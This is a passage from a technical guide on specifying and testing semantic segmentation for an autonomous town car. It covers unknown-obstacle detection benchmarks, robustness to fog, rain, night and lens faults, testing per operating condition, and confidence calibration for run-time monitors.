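The energy is about −10 for the road pixel and −3 for the tyre pixel, so a threshold of −5 would flag only the tyre.

Developers can also train the network on examples of unknown objects. They cut objects out of general photo collections, paste them into street scenes, and train the network to spread its scores evenly over all classes on the pasted pixels. Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, compared networks of the same design with and without this training. When each threshold was set to catch 95 percent of the obstacle pixels in real photographs, the share of other pixels flagged (the false-positive rate at 95 percent detection, or FPR95) was 4.3 percent without the training and 1.0 percent with it.

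The network may learn what pasted objects look like. *OoDDINO* (2025) reports an FPR95 of 1.5 percent on street scenes with pasted objects for PEBAL, which combines such training with an energy score. Shoeb and colleagues list PEBAL at 12.7 percent on real obstacle photographs, but those photographs also show unfamiliar road surfaces, so pasting may not explain the whole difference. Mu and colleagues reduce the risk by moving objects that already appear in street scenes onto the road, so that only their position is unusual, though their detector still flags distant mountains.

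Mask-based networks make it easier to reject a pixel. They predict a set of regions, each with a score for every class and a mask that gives each pixel a weight for how strongly it belongs to the region. A pixel's score for "road" is the sum, over all regions, of the pixel's weight in the region multiplied by the region's score for road. A pixel's class scores need not add up to one, so if the tyre's pixels have low weights in every region, all their class scores stay low and the detector flags them. RbA, a detector of this kind, has an FPR95 of 3.3 percent when trained without pasted objects and 0.08 percent when trained with them. For the BRAVO robustness challenge, *First Place Solution to the ECCV 2024 BRAVO Challenge* (Kerssies, de Geus and Dubbelman, 2024) reports that the mask-based network was the best of those tested at finding unknown objects but gave unreliable confidence scores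 on known ones.

Other detectors measure distance in feature space, where similar-looking image patches lie close together. de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-Time PixOOD*, describe one that works as follows:

1. A pretrained network turns each patch of 14 by 14 pixels into a list of numbers, called its features.
2. During training, the software condenses the features of each known class into 1,000 typical examples.
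3. For a new patch, it measures the distance to the nearest example of each class and computes a score for that class.
4. It compares these two values with those of ordinary patches of the class, and flags the patch if it would be unusual for every class.

*SAFe* (Delić, Runtas and colleagues, 2026) estimates how probable a patch's features are under the known classes, so it needs no examples of unknown objects. A general segmentation model then groups the pixels into objects, and the unknown-object score is set to its minimum wherever that model finds road, pavement, terrain, vegetation or sky. If the model includes a tyre on the road in its road region, this step erases the warning. On one set of small obstacles, grouping and suppression together improved the average precision from 60 to 81 percent but raised the false-positive rate at 95 percent recall (FPR95) from 2.5 to 11.0 percent,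 as would be expected if they erased some obstacles.

Vision-language models connect images with text. One approach compares image features with written descriptions of known and unknown things, but somebody has to write the descriptions. Another uses a model to classify the whole scene. In *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026) gave a model five frames covering five seconds of video and prompted it to answer "normal" or "anomaly". The model took about half a second to answer, during which the town car travels seven metres. It recognised 51 of 66 hazardous clips but also raised an alarm in 84 of 180 normal ones. With its weights compressed in one 4-bit format, it recognised only seven of the 66. Such a model might prompt the car to slow down, but its answer doesn't give the object's position.

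### What the benchmarks contain

Most of this research uses three families of test images. *Lost and Found* (Pinggera, Ramos et al., 2016) contains stereo camera footage of objects such as pallets, tyres and balls placed on German streets. The original set includes children and bicycles among the unknown objects, so later researchers use a version without them. Fishyscapes contains a relabelled selection of these images and a set of images with objects pasted in. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis et al., 2021) contains real photographs collected for two separate tests, called tracks.

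| Test set | Images | Unknown objects | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found, without children and bicycles | 1,043 | Seven kinds, on the road | 0.08% of the image on average |
| Fishyscapes Static | 1,000 | Animals, furniture and other objects pasted into Cityscapes scenes | About 2% of the image in total |
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found | 275 | Small obstacles from Lost and Found | 0.13% on average in the validation images |
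| SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomaly track | 100 | 26 kinds, anywhere in the image | 4.12% on average |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacle track | 327 | 31 kinds, on the road | 0.10% on average |

In a two-megapixel image, 0.10 percent is about 2,100 pixels, or 28 times the area of the tyre 40 metres ahead of the town car. The benchmarks therefore provide little evidence about objects as small as the tyre.

All three families report the FPR95 and the average precision, which summarises precision over all thresholds. SegmentMeIfYouCan also scores whole obstacles, using the adjusted IoU described earlier for people. It counts an obstacle as found if its adjusted IoU exceeds a threshold. It then averages the resulting F1-scores over thresholds from 25 to 75 percent.

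### The best results in pixels per frame

An FPR95 is easier to judge as a number of pixels:

flagged pixels = FPR95 × share of the image scored × pixels in the image

The obstacle track scores only the road, and obstacle-free road makes up about 39 percent of all pixels. Delić and colleagues report the lowest FPR95 on this track, 0.04 percent. In a two-megapixel frame, that is 0.0004 × 0.39 × 2,073,600, or about 320 wrongly flagged pixels. The anomaly track scores nearly the whole scene, where the same detector would wrongly flag about 70,000 pixels.

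| Detector | Track | FPR95 | Wrongly flagged pixels per frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax value, 2021 | Obstacle | 16.6% | 134,500 |
| *OoDDINO*, 2025 | Obstacle | 0.05% | 410 |
| Mu and colleagues, 2026 | Obstacle | 0.07% | 570 |
| Delić and colleagues, 2026 | Obstacle | 0.04% | 320 |
| Mu and colleagues, 2026 | Anomaly | 2.51% | 42,800 |
| Delić and colleagues, 2026 | Anomaly | 4.1% | 69,900 |

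Results have improved since 2021, but 320 pixels is still the area of four distant tyres. The figure is also an average, so most frames might contain no false flags while a few contain thousands.

A detector that raises few false alarms on the road can still raise many elsewhere in the frame. On Lost and Found, de Martino and colleagues measured an FPR95 of 1.81 percent for the road region and 70.49 percent for the full frame. The full-frame rate was higher because the detector rated buildings and vegetation as unusual as the obstacles. A vehicle can avoid much of this problem by checking only the pixels that the module labels as drivable, since an unknown object with any other label is already outside free space.

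The detector with the lowest FPR95 takes 7.7 seconds per image on a workstation graphics card, and the town car travels 107 metres in that time. De Martino and colleagues reached 75 frames a second on an embedded computer with images 640 pixels wide, but they measured the 1.81 percent with images 2,048 pixels wide. Shrinking an image from 1,920 to 640 pixels wide would leave the distant tyre about five pixels wide and two high, much smaller than one 14-pixel patch. A supplier should report speed and accuracy for the same configuration.

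### Pixels or whole obstacles

Requiring an FPR95 below 0.1 percent would be easy to test and useful for comparing versions during development but, like a pooled IoU, it would let one large object outweigh several small ones. For example, a detector that flags all of a one-metre crate 10 metres ahead and none of six tyres 40 metres ahead has found 96 percent of the obstacle pixels but only one of the seven obstacles.

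The choice of measure also changes which detector looks best. In the survey by Shoeb and colleagues, RbA has a lower FPR95 on the obstacle track than a detector called UNO (0.08 against 0.16 percent), but its average F1-score for whole obstacles is also lower (57 against 78 percent). On Lost and Found, the detector with the highest average F1-score, 73 percent, has an FPR95 of 100 percent. It probably gives more than 5 percent of the obstacle pixels the lowest possible score, so it can only catch 95 percent of them by flagging every pixel.

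The pass mark should therefore count whole obstacles above a stated height, at distances where the car can still stop. The height depends on what the car can safely drive over. Pinggera and colleagues treated objects lower than five centimetres as harmless. The example below uses 15 centimetres, assuming that anything taller could hit the underbody. A manufacturer would need a separate limit for lower objects that could damage a tyre or throw a motorcyclist. The distances are the same as for a person because the car needs the same room to stop.

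The permitted miss rate follows from the same calculation as before. If the manufacturer tolerates 10⁻⁶ failures to respond per hour and the car meets one such obstacle every 100 hours, perception as a whole may miss one in 10,000. With these illustrative numbers, the requirement could read:

> On dry or wet town roads in daylight, the module shall mark as not drivable every object that is at least 15 centimetres high and 30 centimetres wide and lies in the planned path or within half a metre of it, whether or not the object belongs to a trained class. It shall do so in three consecutive frames while the object is between 40 and 26 metres away. In each frame, at least half of the object's visible pixels shall carry an obstacle label or an unknown-object flag. A class map that arrives more than 100 milliseconds after the shutter counts as a miss. The module's failure rate per encounter shall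 not exceed its share of the 10⁻⁴ perception budget, and tests shall support this at 95 percent confidence. False obstacles that last three frames in the same region shall occur at most once per 100 hours of driving.

The module doesn't have to identify the object correctly, so labelling a tyre as a wall still meets the requirement. The limit on false obstacles is much looser than the limit on needless emergency stops, so other sensors must confirm an unknown object before the car brakes hard for it.

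This requirement may be too strict for the town car's camera. The smallest object the requirement covers fills only about 28 pixels at 40 metres, and the standard processing for the obstacle track discards detections smaller than 50 pixels. The same object would fill about 150 pixels in the Lost and Found camera, which has a focal length of 2,300 pixels. The requirement can therefore determine the choice of camera as well as detector.

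### Staged objects and class-free geometry

A good benchmark score may not predict performance on the road, because researchers chose and placed the objects. The obstacle track includes stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps, but has only 388 obstacles. Even if these were a random sample of real encounters, detecting all of them would show only that a detector's miss rate is below about 0.8 percent, with 95 percent confidence. Chan, Lis and colleagues warn that their benchmark can't certify a detector for real use and that developers may tune their methods to it.

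Results on other data support this objection. Delić and colleagues tested detectors trained on Cityscapes on ISSU, a larger and newer benchmark. RbA and UNO had FPR95 values of 0.1 and 0.2 percent on the obstacle track in that comparison, but 69 to 91 percent on ISSU's road obstacles. The rate for the team's own detector rose much less, from 0.04 percent to between 1.7 and 4.8 percent.

A car can also detect obstacles by shape instead of appearance. Stereo cameras and lidar measure shape, which requires no class list. For each small patch of the image, the stereo method of Pinggera and colleagues tests whether a nearly level surface or a steep one fits better. It calculates how each surface would look in the other camera's image and compares the result with the actual image. If the steep surface fits clearly better, the method treats the patch as part of an obstacle. It can find objects five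 centimetres high at 20 metres, which is far enough for the town car at 30 km/h but too close at 50 km/h.

Geometric methods only partly make up for what appearance-based methods miss. At about three false detections per frame, the stereo method covered roughly 40 percent of an obstacle's area on average. Lidar is more precise and, according to *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025), works well in changing light, but its beams spread out with distance. Beams 0.2 degrees apart vertically are 14 centimetres apart at 40 metres, so only one or two will hit an object 15 centimetres high. Small, low objects are therefore hard to detect by either appearance or geometry, and a manufacturer can't assume that the two methods miss them independently.

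Geometric methods also miss hazards with almost no height. None of the stereo methods in the Lost and Found tests detected a low piece of square timber. Oil, ice and a loose metal sheet are nearly level with the road. Standing water appears as a level surface, or as a gap in the data if the laser pulses bounce away, and the sensor doesn't measure its depth in either case. Potholes lie below the road surface, so a method that only detects things above it will miss them.

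The car has to detect flat hazards by their appearance, and current methods do this poorly. When Runwal and colleagues tested their vision-language model on single images of road damage, the best configuration recognised 806 of 1,715 damaged roads and wrongly flagged 168 of 447 undamaged ones. Appearance-based detectors also tend to flag harmless flat objects, such as a piece of cardboard. Flat hazards therefore need their own requirement, with a gentler response than emergency braking. For example, the car could slow to 30 km/h when it detects possible standing water, and stop only if it can't find a dry path around it.

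## Testing under weather, darkness, new places and damaged images

The town car's ODD includes rain and night, so its module has to meet the limits on missed people and objects in those conditions as well as on clear days, but most training images show clear days. A distribution shift is a difference between the training images and the images the module receives in use. Bad weather, darkness, an unfamiliar city and a dirty lens all cause such shifts, and each affects different classes.

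### How weather and darkness change the image

Fog weakens the light from an object and adds light scattered by the droplets in between. The share of the object's contrast that survives over a distance of d metres is

t = exp(−β × d)

where β measures the density of the fog. Leta, Kyrkou and colleagues (2026), in *LiDSeg*, test networks on Cityscapes images with artificial fog. In their densest fog, β is 0.02 per metre. The person 40 metres ahead of the town car then keeps 45 percent of their contrast, while someone 10 metres ahead keeps 82 percent. Fog therefore does most damage to distant people, who already cover few pixels.

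Rain and snow mainly alter surfaces. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ICM*, point out that road, pavement and sky have no distinctive shape, so a network must recognise them by texture. A wet pavement looks like road, and snow can hide the edge between the two. People and cars keep their outlines, although falling snow and raindrops add noise to the image.

Cameras capture less information at night. A person 40 metres away receives a sixteenth as much light from a car's headlights as someone 10 metres away. The random variation in a camera's light count grows with the square root of the count, so the signal from the more distant person is only a quarter as strong relative to the noise. Stracke, Nimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Robustness from Biologically Inspired Sparse Contrast Representations*, also list glare and colours that shift with the lighting as problems at night.

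Leta and colleagues measured how similarly each condition changes an image's channels. The correlation was 0.81 to 0.86 for fog, rain and snow, but about 0.50 for night. A uniform correction across the whole image can remove much of the haze from fog, but it can't correct uneven lighting, such as a street lamp on one side and deep shadow on the other.

### The ACDC dataset

The standard test for these conditions is ACDC, a dataset that Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) recorded in Switzerland. It has 4,006 labelled images, about 1,000 each for fog, night, rain and snow. The team drove every route again in clear daylight and used GPS to match each image with a clear one of the same place.

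If annotators label only what they can see, a person hidden in darkness is left out of the true class map, so the module's failure to detect them isn't counted as an error. To address this, ACDC's annotators first labelled what was unmistakable in the bad-weather image, then used the matching clear image and the surrounding video to fill in the rest, leaving out anything still unclear. Each image took 3.3 hours on average. The clear image helps with kerbs and buildings, but only the video can help with pedestrians, because they were gone by the time the car returned.

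The dataset has limits for anyone approving the town car:

- Each recording has one adverse condition, so the set contains no rain at night.
- Labelled images from one recording are at least 20 seconds or 50 metres apart, so they can't show whether a module finds a person in three consecutive frames.
- The camera was behind the windscreen in fog, rain and snow but in front of it at night and in clear weather, so a comparison between conditions also compares mountings.

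### Results by condition

Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick (2025), in *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions*, trained a network called REIN on four sets of images. REIN adds small trainable parts to a large pretrained network. The table gives REIN's mIoU in percent on ACDC's validation images.

| Training images | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC's clear images | 78.6 | 83.5 | 78.7 | 77.0 | 57.8 |
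| The same, plus simply edited copies | 78.2 | 83.3 | 79.5 | 77.8 | 60.6 |
| The same, plus a mix of edited and generated bad-weather images | 81.7 | 83.4 | 79.0 | 77.9 | 60.5 |
| Clear images plus real bad-weather images | 78.8 | 85.5 | 82.4 | 82.5 | 62.1 |

The network trained on clear images did better in fog than in clear weather. Fog can't have helped it, so the foggy scenes must have been easier for other reasons. Comparisons down a column are therefore more reliable than comparisons along a row. Still, in all four rows, scores at night are about 20 points lower than in every other condition. Darkness is also too common to treat as an exception, since Shapiro and colleagues cite a figure that 50 percent of road deaths occur at night.

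The mIoU can point to the wrong condition for people. Sakaridis and colleagues trained a separate network of the same design for each condition and tested it in that condition:

| Condition | mIoU | Person, IoU | Rider, IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 68.7% | 53.5% | 32.1% |
| Night | 59.2% | 67.4% | 41.1% |
| Rain | 73.5% | 70.8% | 33.4% |
| Snow | 70.5% | 78.2% | 35.9% |

Segmentation of persons and riders was worst in fog, although overall mIoU was more than nine points higher in fog than at night. The night average was low partly because the IoU for trucks was only 8.3 percent. The team attributes the fog result to low contrast combined with the small size of distant people.

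Leta and colleagues found the opposite on the validation images. Their networks scored about 67 percent for persons in fog and 39 to 41 percent at night. They scored 75 percent or more for riders in fog, over twice the figure in the table. Both the networks and the images differ between the two sets of results. The test set has 500 images per condition, while the validation set has only about 100. A few cyclists can determine the rider score in a set that small, so it is not a sound basis for a pass mark.

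The highest ACDC test score that Shapiro and colleagues list, averaged over all classes, is 78.8 percent, for SoMA. VLTSeg and REIN, which are based on large vision-language models or similar pretrained backbones, follow with 77.9 and 77.6 percent. In 2026, the guided network of Leta and colleagues reached an mIoU of 75.1 percent, with 75.2 percent for persons and 55.0 percent for riders. HRNet, the best network in the original ACDC paper, had scored about the same on people in 2021, with 75.5 percent for persons and 54.0 percent for riders. The newer network is much smaller, with 40 million parameters against HRNet's 66 million.

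Some published scores also come from the test set and others from the validation set. The guided network scored 64.6 percent at night on the test set, while networks of this kind scored 55 to 56 percent on the validation set. A supplier who quotes a night score therefore has to say which set it comes from.

### Training on real and artificial bad weather

Training on labelled real images from each condition is the most reliable remedy. In Shapiro's table, it adds 5.5 points in snow and 4.3 at night without lowering the clear-weather score. Some of the gap remains because labels can't make up for light that never reached the sensor.

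Training on images of one condition is a poor substitute for training on images of another. Sakaridis and colleagues trained versions of DeepLabv3+, a widely used network, on images of different conditions and tested each version on night images. The mIoU was 25.0 percent after training on clear images, 38 to 46 percent after training on fog, rain or snow, and 59.2 percent after training on night images.

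One network trained on all conditions generally did better than the four specialist networks, and Leta and colleagues gained up to 12 points at night this way. Using a single network also means the car doesn't have to select one for the weather and risk selecting the wrong one.

Generated images cost less because they reuse the labels of the clear originals. Shapiro and colleagues used a driving simulator to replay the same scenes in clear and bad weather, then used the pairs to train a second network to turn real clear images into foggy, wet, snowy or dark ones. The final training mix also included copies with simple changes to brightness, colour and sharpness. At night, those simple changes alone did as well as the whole mix (60.6 against 60.5 percent), so they are worth trying first.

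Artificial fog allows a controlled test because everything else in the scene stays the same. The table shows results for DDRNet, a fast network, with and without the guidance that Leta and colleagues added.

| Network | Clear | Light fog | Medium fog | Dense fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDRNet | 77.8% | 66.1% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| DDRNet, wider, trained on fog | 78.2% | 68.5% | 64.0% | 57.8% |
| DDRNet with guidance, trained on fog | 76.9% | 76.2% | 75.6% | 74.1% |

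A second, small encoder provides the guidance. During training, it helps reconstruct the clear image from the foggy one, so it learns to keep the information that is still present despite the fog. The team then discards the reconstruction part and feeds the encoder's features into the segmentation network.

The loss in dense fog shrinks from 21.7 points to 2.8, but performance in clear weather drops by about one point. Training on the same fog without guidance helped surprisingly little, and someone else should repeat that comparison before a manufacturer relies on it.

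The guided networks, which had not been trained on any real fog, scored 50 to 54 percent on two sets of real foggy street scenes. That was 8 to 15 points better than the unguided versions but about 20 points below the guided networks' scores in dense artificial fog. Both sets are small, and their streets and cameras also differ from those in Cityscapes.

The label "dense" can also mislead. If visibility is the distance at which 5 percent of the contrast remains, it is about 3/β, or 150 metres in the densest artificial fog. When visibility falls to 50 metres, only 9 percent of the contrast remains for a person 40 metres away. A requirement should therefore state visibility in metres.

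### Cleaning the image first

Another remedy is to restore a clear image before segmenting it. Leta and colleagues compared two methods of this kind with their own on an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Orin, an embedded computer, using the same segmentation network and images of 1,024 by 512 pixels.

| Method | Images per second | Time per image | mIoU in dense artificial fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restormer, then segmentation | 18 | 56 ms | 72.3% |
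| DehazeFormer, then segmentation | 54 | 19 ms | 71.5% |
| Guided segmentation | 83 | 12 ms | 74.2% |

The town requirement allows 100 milliseconds from the shutter to the class map, and the combination with Restormer would use more than half of that. Restoration is also designed to produce an image that looks right. If it smooths away a faint dark shape as noise, the segmentation network cannot label that shape as a person. *Ultra* (2026) trains restoration and segmentation together to avoid this problem, and reaches 73.0 percent on ACDC.

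Guided DDRNet is faster still, at 205 images a second, although the guidance slows it from 350. The paper lists the same accuracy figures beside the amount of computation needed for images of 2,048 by 1,024 pixels, so speed and accuracy may have been measured at different image sizes. At the smaller size, the distant person would be about half as tall and wide.

Stracke and colleagues use a much simpler filter that needs no training. It subtracts blurred copies of the image from the original, which leaves the local contrast. Light added evenly across the image cancels out, but dimming the image still weakens the filter's output. All versions of the filter improved results at night without worsening those on Cityscapes.

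The team could also set the weakest 70 percent of the filtered values to zero without lowering average accuracy. This is a risk for the grey coat on a wet grey road, because the edge of the coat is the kind of weak contrast this step deletes.

### Adapting to unlabelled images

Domain adaptation uses labelled images from clear days and unlabelled images from bad weather. A teacher network labels the bad-weather images, and a student network trains on those labels together with the correct labels for the clear-weather images. The teacher's weights slowly follow the student's, so both networks improve.

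Li and colleagues add a step that divides each image into 64 patches and finds those where the teacher's confidence is low, such as a patch of rain-soaked pavement. They cover that patch with confidently labelled pavement from the same image and train the student to predict the same labels as before. Their network reached 75.7 percent on ACDC, compared with 75.0 percent for HRNet trained with full labels in 2021, but it also started from a much newer pretrained network.

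The pasting applies only to eight background classes such as road and sky, so it doesn't directly help the module segment people. If the teacher confidently labels the grey coat as road, the student learns to label such coats as road too, and an average score won't reveal this. A team that adapts a module this way still needs correctly labelled images of people in bad weather to test it.

Gains on one set of night images may not carry over to another. *Heuristic Self-Paced Learning for Domain Adaptive Semantic Segmentation under Adverse Conditions* (2026) reports 59.3 percent on one set and 52.8 percent on another, Dark Zurich.

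A module can also keep adapting while the car drives. The survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) compares several methods on ACDC, starting from a network that scored 40.3 percent at night without adaptation. The best method in its table of results by condition raised this to 44.2 percent. The well-known method TENT, which relies on a type of layer that this network doesn't have, lowered it to 37.5 percent. Even a method that works poses a problem for approval, because the module gradually changes from the one that the testers measured.

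### Larger networks and other sensors

Large pretrained networks were trained on far more varied images than any driving dataset contains, which probably explains why REIN does so well in fog and rain even though the street scenes it was trained on were all clear. But REIN still loses 20 points at night, and networks of its kind have around 300 million parameters, compared with eight million for guided DDRNet. So a supplier who offers such a network should show that it meets the delay limit on the car's own computer.

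Pretraining on text doesn't guarantee good results for every class either. *Open-vocabulary* networks accept class names as text, so they can label classes they had no training masks for. But a manufacturer can't safely add a class such as "rider" by name alone. In *Open-Vocabulary Domain Generalization in Urban-Scene Segmentation* (2026), such networks scored 44 to 55 percent for persons on ACDC, but none reached 15 percent for riders.

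Other sensors fail under different conditions from cameras. Lidar supplies its own light, so darkness hardly affects it, but fog scatters its pulses. Radar passes through fog but gives a coarse picture of a pedestrian. A thermal camera can pick out a warm person on a dark street, though less clearly on a summer evening when the road is warm too. These sensors are the best solution when the camera image no longer contains the necessary information. They don't improve the module's own score, and they can support the safety case only in conditions where tests show that they work.

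### New cities and countries

In a new city, road surfaces and markings look different, some vehicles belong to no trained class, and people may walk where the training images show none. Bai, Zhuge and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Invariant Fusion and Refinement for Domain Generalized Semantic Segmentation*, tested how well a network segments street scenes from datasets not used to train it. The network combines two frozen pretrained networks, one that links images to text and one that captures fine structure.

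| Training images | Mapillary Vistas | BDD100K |
|---|---|---|
| Real street scenes | 78.5% | 67.6% |
| Computer-generated scenes | 72.0% | 62.5% |

Scores were five to seven points higher with real scenes than with generated ones. The gap between the two test sets is harder to explain because BDD100K's images were taken in the United States and with different cameras. Sakaridis and colleagues also found fog, night, rain or snow in 1,346 of its 10,000 labelled images. They consider the labels of those images unreliable, so some of the network's apparent errors may be labelling mistakes.

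IDD-AW, the Indian dataset described earlier, has a similar problem. Its images combine unfamiliar traffic with bad weather, so testers can't tell which of the two caused a low score. To separate the two effects, they need clear and bad-weather images of the same streets, taken with the car's own camera and labelled by the same rules.

Testers should also keep whole cities out of the training data. If they divide images at random, frames from the same street end up in both training and test data, and the module can score well by recognising the street. ACDC avoids this by using separate areas for training, validation and testing, even across different weather.

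A new place also needs its own count of encounters, because the permitted miss rate depends on how often people step into the road.

### Dirt, drops, glare and blur

Problems at the camera can also damage the image when the view of the street is clear. A raindrop three millimetres wide on the windscreen, five centimetres in front of the town car's lens, would distort an area about 60 pixels wide, while the person 40 metres ahead is only 13 pixels wide.

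The drop stays in the same place in the image, and a person standing in the path of a car that drives straight at them stays in roughly the same place too. The drop can therefore hide the person in frame after frame until they appear large enough to show around it, or until the wiper passes. Testers need whole sequences with the same drop or smear in every frame, because random noise added separately to each frame doesn't reproduce this effect.

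Motion blur depends on exposure time, which is longer in the dark. If the car turns at 20 degrees a second and the exposure lasts 20 milliseconds, the image shifts by seven pixels, about half the width of the distant person. A pedestrian crossing at walking pace in front of a car driving straight moves by less than one pixel in the same time. Blur tests should therefore include turns at night, when a driver is also likely to meet someone crossing the side street.

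Low sun and oncoming headlights push pixels to their maximum value, and software cannot recover the lost detail. Underexposure pushes pixels to their minimum value, with the same result. Brightening or darkening finished images simulates these effects poorly, because the detail in clipped areas is missing from both the original and the edited image. It is better to vary the real camera's exposure or edit the raw sensor data before the module's pre-processing.

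For each fault, testers can raise the severity in steps and record the level at which the module first fails to meet its limit. If the module fails once drops cover 5 percent of the windscreen area in front of the lens, the wiper or lens cleaner must keep coverage below 5 percent, and the car can use the same figure as the threshold for no longer relying on the camera.

### Deliberate manipulation

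Someone could also mislead the module on purpose with an adversarial patch, like the one in the stop-sign example. Researchers have tested such patches on segmentation networks in digital images, in driving simulators and as printed boards outdoors. A patch pasted directly into an image can change labels well beyond its own edges. Patches have had a much weaker effect outdoors, because distance, viewing angle, lighting and printing alter how the pattern appears in the camera image.

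This makes patches less urgent than darkness, but an attacker can keep trying until one works, and researchers' failed attempts are weak evidence that attackers will fail too. A useful test places patches beside the road and checks whether the network still labels people near them correctly. It should include patches designed against the exact network in the car, because an attacker might obtain a copy.

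Randomised smoothing gives a mathematical guarantee against small changes to the image. For each pixel, it works as follows:

1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise with standard deviation σ to each.
2. Run the network on every copy and give the pixel its most frequent label.
3. Calculate a lower bound p on the probability that a noisy copy gives this label.

If p is above one half, no change to the image smaller than r can alter the smoothed label, where

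r = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all colour values in the image.

If colour values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.25 and all of 100 noisy copies agree, then p is at least 0.97 with 95 percent confidence, and r is 0.47. The rectangle around the distant person has 559 pixels, or 1,677 colour values. If an attacker spreads a change of size r evenly over them, each value changes by 0.0115, or about three of the usual 255 brightness steps. A printed patch changes them by far more, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

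The guarantee also doesn't show that the label is right. If the network labels the grey coat as road in all 100 copies, the guarantee means that small changes won't correct the error. The guarantee doesn't cover fog, drops or blur, which change the image by much more than r. It holds for one pixel at a time, and certifying every pixel of a person together requires more copies.

The car also has to run the same noisy procedure while driving, which takes a lot of computation. At guided DDRNet's speed of 205 images a second, processing 100 copies takes about half a second, during which the town car travels almost seven metres. For now, smoothing is more useful for comparing networks in the laboratory than as protection on the road.

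### Dividing the ODD into condition cells

Because the limits apply to each ODD condition separately, the test report needs a result for each combination of conditions. The team first lists the attributes that affect the image and divides each into levels, much as the York team divided its motorway into partial domains. For the town car, with fog added to its ODD, the list might be:

| Attribute | Levels | How the car could recognise the level |
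|---|---|---|
| Light | Day, dusk, night with street lighting | Light sensor |
| Air and road | Dry, wet, fog with at least 150 metres of visibility | Rain sensor, measured contrast of distant objects |
| Place | Cities in the training data, other cities | Map |
| Windscreen | Clean, drops or dirt | Comparison with other cameras |

This gives 3 × 3 × 2 × 2, or 36 cells. One covers a wet road at dusk in a familiar city with a clean windscreen, the conditions in which the car meets the person in the grey coat. The team can remove cells for conditions that cannot occur in practice, but should record why. A cell with no test data counts as failed.

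Each cell then needs a limit on missed people. The full budget is too small to verify separately in every cell, so the team might first screen modules by requiring a miss rate below one in 1,000 encounters in each cell. A module that fails this screen cannot meet the full budget.

Testing more cells raises the chance that one exceeding the limit passes by luck. If the true miss rate in all 36 cells is just above the limit and the team tests each at 95 percent confidence, there is up to an 84 percent chance that at least one passes. To keep that chance below 5 percent, each cell needs about 6,600 encounters without a miss. ACDC has 500 test images per condition, which would be far too few even if each showed a separate encounter.

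Edited images can help to find weak cells before the expensive test driving starts. In *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) change the weather in a photograph, or the colour, material, size or position of one object, and adjust or reuse the existing labels. In their tests on everyday photographs, networks that accept text were no more robust than ordinary ones when objects changed size or position. A team could use this approach to give the same pedestrian 20 different coats and see which ones cause the network to miss the pedestrian. The edits may introduce flaws, so a pass on edited images shouldn't count towards the limit.

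The main figure in the report should come from the worst cell, meaning the one whose confidence interval for the miss rate has the highest upper end. Suppose the module misses two people in 20,000 encounters in one cell and nobody in 50 encounters in another. At 95 percent confidence, the true miss rate could be as high as 0.03 percent in the first cell and 5.8 percent in the second, so the second counts as worse even though the module missed nobody there.

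### Turning a failed cell into a restriction

If retraining doesn't fix a failed cell, the manufacturer can remove it from the ODD or lower the speed there. A lower speed helps when the module finds people reliably but too late. The required range is the distance at which the camera must take the last useful image, plus the distance the car travels between the first and third of the three consecutive frames. With the town car's delays, ten frames a second and braking on a wet road, this gives:

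| Speed | Range at which reliable detection must begin |
|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 28.5 m |
| 40 km/h | 20.6 m |
| 30 km/h | 14.0 m |
| 20 km/h | 8.7 m |

If tests in a foggy cell show reliable detection only within 21 metres, the speed limit for that cell is 40 km/h. Slowing down helps in fog because a slower car can detect people at shorter distances, where they keep more of their contrast. When visibility is 50 metres, a person 14 metres away keeps 43 percent of their contrast, about as much as someone 40 metres away in the dense artificial fog. The module might therefore work at 30 km/h in fog where it would fail at 50 km/h. The manufacturer has to confirm this by repeating the cell's test at the lower speed.

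Lowering the speed helps much less if the module misses a person at every distance, as it may with someone in a grey coat at dusk or behind a smear on the windscreen. The manufacturer then has to exclude that condition from the system's permitted operating conditions or show that another sensor detects the person.

Either restriction works only if the car can tell which cell it is in. Darkness and a wet windscreen are easy to measure, but fog is harder to recognise, as Taylor's team found with camera images. Where the car can't distinguish two cells, it has to apply the stricter limit in both. For example, if it can't tell thin fog from thick, it has to drive at the thick-fog speed whenever it detects fog.

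## Detecting the module's own errors while driving

The module will sometimes label a person as road, even in conditions where it passed its tests. A run-time monitor checks during driving whether the vehicle can rely on the module's output. Most monitors start from the module's confidence. If the module labels a pixel on a person's coat as road with a confidence of 0.53, a monitor that flags anything below 0.6 will catch the error. If the confidence is 0.99, the same monitor will miss it. These monitors therefore work well only if low confidence reliably coincides with wrong labels.

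### Calibration

A module is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of all pixels with a confidence of 0.8, for example, 80 percent should have the correct label. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Testers sort pixels into groups by confidence, take the gap between mean confidence and the share of correct labels in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Here is an invented example with 10,000 pixels:

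| Confidence | Pixels | Mean confidence | Correct labels | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 9,000 | 98% | 99% | 1 point | 0.9 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 700 | 80% | 70% | 10 points | 0.7 |
| Below 0.7 | 300 | 55% | 45% | 10 points | 0.3 |

The ECE is 1.9 percentage points, which looks good. In a two-megapixel image with the same proportions, the module could label a person 40 metres ahead as road with a confidence of 0.98. The person fills at most 559 pixels, so the miss would change the ECE by less than 0.03 points. The ECE would even improve, because the top group's accuracy was slightly higher than its confidence and the new errors would narrow that gap.

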